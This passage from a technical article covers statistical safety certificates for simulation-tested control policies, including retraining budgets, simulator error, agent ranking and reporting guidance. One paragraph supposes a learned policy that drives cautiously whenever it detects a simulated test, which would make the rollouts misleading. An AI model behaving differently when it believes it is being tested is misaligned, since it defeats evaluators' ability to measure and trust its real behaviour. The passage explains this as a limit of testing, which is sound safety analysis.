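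The tests also involve less learning than the methods allow. The policies were steering rules, fixed action sequences and conventional controllers, except for one neural network that chose actions for grasping. Its guarantee held only for objects from the training distribution.

### Retraining and repeated updates

Retraining changes the policy and therefore the failure set, so the old certificate no longer applies. Evidence about the disturbances still applies, as does any radius based on it, but p must be estimated again from new rollouts. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong also grows with repeated updates, reaching 64 percent for 20 certificates if each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong.

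Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address both problems without an ambiguity set. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a policy that already runs safely in production, the setting where the system does its real work. It trains a candidate replacement in simulation, then tests the candidate on production data from the current policy. The cost at each step of a recorded trajectory gets a weight, which is the product, over that step and all earlier ones, of

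(probability of the recorded action under the candidate) / (probability of that action under the current policy)

The average total weighted cost per trajectory estimates the candidate policy's cost in production before it runs there. The disturbance distribution cancels out of the weights because it is the same for both policies. An inaccurate simulator therefore makes good candidates harder to find but does not weaken the guarantee.

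Dejavu divides a fixed error budget among its tests so that the budget covers an unlimited series of updates. It releases half the budget first, then a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on, which adds up to the whole. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the next test. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5 percent for all updates together, plus 2.5 percent for the initial policy.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with 20 training runs each: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a walker on a partly icy lake. A second simulator with different physics stood in for production. Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its budget on all three benchmarks. An older method of the same kind was also safe but hardly improved its policies. SPiDR, which trains on randomised simulators and penalises states where their predictions differ, was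 safe too, but it earned less reward and needed a penalty tuned to each production environment.

The guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds a cap of about 2.7. The method cuts larger weights down to the cap, which makes it underestimate a candidate's cost. Without any cuts, the average weight would be 1. It was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.98 for the ice walker, so the assumption failed on all three. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the paper's formula would allow an underestimate of up to 20 for the running robot, four times its cost limit of 5. The actual error may be much smaller, but the evidence that these runs were safe comes more from costs measured in the second simulator than from the theorem.

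The limit also applies to an average cost, not to a failure probability, so a running robot that briefly breaks the speed limit in every episode can still count as safe. If one applied the test to a single possible failure per episode, with a limit of one in a million and the same cap, the first candidate would need about 22 million failure-free production episodes to pass.

### Errors that no radius covers

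The simulator determines which disturbances cause failure. If the real system has a different failure set F′, its failure probability under the true model Q satisfies

Q(F′) ≤ Q(F) + Q(F′ outside F)

The ambiguity set limits only the first term, but an order-infinity Wasserstein ball offers some protection against the second. If every disturbance in F′ lies within a distance s of F, enlarging the radius from r to r + s also covers the error in the simulator. In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.1 lower than simulated and the true mean is 0.1 higher. The agent then fails 2.6 times in a million, which is exactly the bound at radius 0.2. To choose s, the engineer has to know how wrong the simulator can be.

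Engineers can also model some errors in the dynamics as disturbances. For the F-16, Cherenson and colleagues fitted formulas for six aerodynamic coefficients to flight-simulator data and treated the fitting errors as noise. Such noise can represent a wing that produces less lift than expected, but not a delay between a command and the controls' response. In Tangri and Calliess's navigation benchmark, the production environment applied each action one step late and also changed the motor strength, mass and damping, while SPiDR's randomised simulators varied only the motor strength. SPiDR stayed safe, but only with a penalty chosen by trying it in production.

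New kinds of disturbance, such as missed detections, cause a similar problem if the simulator leaves them out.

The definition of failure can leave out important events too. In the cylinder test, a robot that drives in circles for five seconds counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector, and kept only trajectories in which the arm placed the box near its target. A certificate from those data applies only to episodes that end in successful placement, so it does not account for dropped boxes.

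The same test shows how easily a small change can put starting positions outside the support of the nominal model. The box starts at a random point in a square with sides of 0.2 metres, and in deployment the square shifts by 1 centimetre along both axes. Nearly 10 percent of deployment boxes then start outside the original square, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the starting positions is infinite. Zhao and colleagues instead used 800 trajectories of each kind to estimate the total variation distance between the resulting prediction errors, but this estimate has no upper confidence limit.

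Other people and agents may also adapt to the policy after deployment. Suppose drivers cut in front of a truck in 1 percent of episodes, and the truck collides in one of every 10,000 cut-ins and never otherwise, so p is one in a million. If drivers learn that the truck always gives way and start cutting in during 20 percent of episodes, the failure rate rises to 20 in a million. The change in cut-in frequency alone has a divergence of 0.43. Recordings made before deployment could not show this change, because it is a response to the policy. A ball at each time step can include drivers who react within an episode, but its radius must be large enough to cover habits that drivers have not yet formed.

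A learned policy might also behave differently when its observations reveal a test. If it drives cautiously whenever the scene looks simulated, the rollouts measure only the cautious behaviour. If the clue is part of the modelled disturbances, it sets a minimum radius for any ball that contains the field model. For example, if a policy recognises 90 percent of field episodes as real and mistakes only 10 percent of simulated ones for real, the two distributions must be at least 0.8 apart in total variation and 1.76 in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the clue is something the disturbance model leaves out, such as the texture of the road surface, the bound gives no protection at any radius.

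### Ranking two agents

If two agents face the same nominal model and the same f-divergence ball, the agent with the higher p has a worst case at least as high, so the ball cannot reverse the safety ranking that p gives. For a fixed q above p, the left-hand side of the two-outcome equation is convex in p and reaches its minimum of zero at p = q, so it never increases as p rises towards q. If the worst case of the agent with the lower p is above the other agent's p, the ball therefore allows that value for the other agent too. Otherwise, the other agent's p is already at least as high as that worst case. The two worst cases can tie, for instance when the radius is so large that both equal 1. The ranking result also holds for Rényi sets.

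However, two agents' worst-case failure probabilities can be much closer than their nominal ones. At a radius of 0.005, agents with nominal failure probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion have Kullback-Leibler bounds of 870 and 420 in a million.

The order can change if the agents have divergence balls of different sizes. Suppose one agent has a p of two in a million and always finishes in 200 steps, while another has a p of one in a million and takes 1,000. With a divergence of 0.005 per step, the radii are 1 and 5. The worst-case failure probabilities are about 10 percent for the faster agent and 41 percent for the slower one, even though the slower one has the lower p.

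Using the same Wasserstein ball for both agents can still reverse their order. In the earlier truck example, the error has standard deviations of 2 metres along the road and 0.2 metres across it. One agent again fails when the error along the road exceeds 9.5 metres, but the other now fails only when the error across it exceeds 1 metre.

| | Fails along the road | Fails across the road |
|---|---|---|
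| Nominal p | 1.0 in a million | 0.29 in a million |
| q, errors may move by 0.1 metres | 1.3 in a million | 3.4 in a million |
| q, errors may move by 0.1 standard deviations | 1.7 in a million | 0.48 in a million |

The second agent is less than a third as likely as the first to fail under the nominal model, but more than twice as likely to fail in the first worst case. Measuring distance in standard deviations restores the nominal ranking. Such a reversal is useful if the metric reflects what the engineer knows about the sensor, but a metric chosen for convenience makes the ranking arbitrary.

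A lower worst case also does not imply a lower true failure probability, because the worst model usually differs between agents. Suppose a disturbance is modeled as standard normal, and one agent fails when it exceeds 4.753 while another fails when it falls below −4.8. The second agent has the lower p, and it also has the lower q for every ball that treats the two directions alike. But if the true mean is −0.1, the first agent fails 0.61 times in a million and the second 1.3 times.

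Running both agents on the same disturbance sequences compares them more directly. If every sequence that makes agent A fail also makes agent B fail, A is at least as safe as B under every disturbance model, so the comparison needs no ball. A single rollout in which A fails and B succeeds disproves this condition. If no such rollout occurs, such sequences may still exist, but the test gives an upper confidence limit on their nominal probability.

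Choosing the agent with the lowest estimated bound adds a sampling error. Vincent and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They tested 20 motion plans with 30 rollouts each and picked the plan with the lowest upper limit on its cost, at 80 percent confidence. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen plan's limit held less than 80 percent of the time unless they corrected for the number of plans. If all 20 plans were equally good and each limit held exactly 80 percent of the time, the lowest limit would hold only 1.2 percent of the time.

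### What to report with a bound

Readers can judge the condition behind a published q only if they know what went into it. A report should state:

- which version of the policy and the simulator the engineer tested, and what counted as a failure
- the nominal model, including the events to which it gives zero probability
- the variable that the ball covers, such as one reading, a whole noise sequence or the frequency of rain
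- the divergence, with its order, scaling and direction, or the Wasserstein distance, with its order, metric and units
- the radius and its source, whether recordings, named alternatives or judgement
- the numbers of rollouts and failures, the confidence level and how many agents were compared
- the nominal p or its upper limit, next to q

For the trucking planner, the entry would list the Gaussian model of position errors, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.005 around the whole noise sequence, and no collisions in 2,000 rollouts. The worst-case collision probability would be at most 0.68 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The entry would also have to make clear that the radius is only an illustration and is not based on measurements. In an episode of 100 steps, that radius covers a constant sideways error of at most 0.01 standard deviations, or about 2 millimetres. A sensor mounted slightly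 off-centre could easily cause a larger error, and the cut-in collisions came from position errors that stayed to one side.
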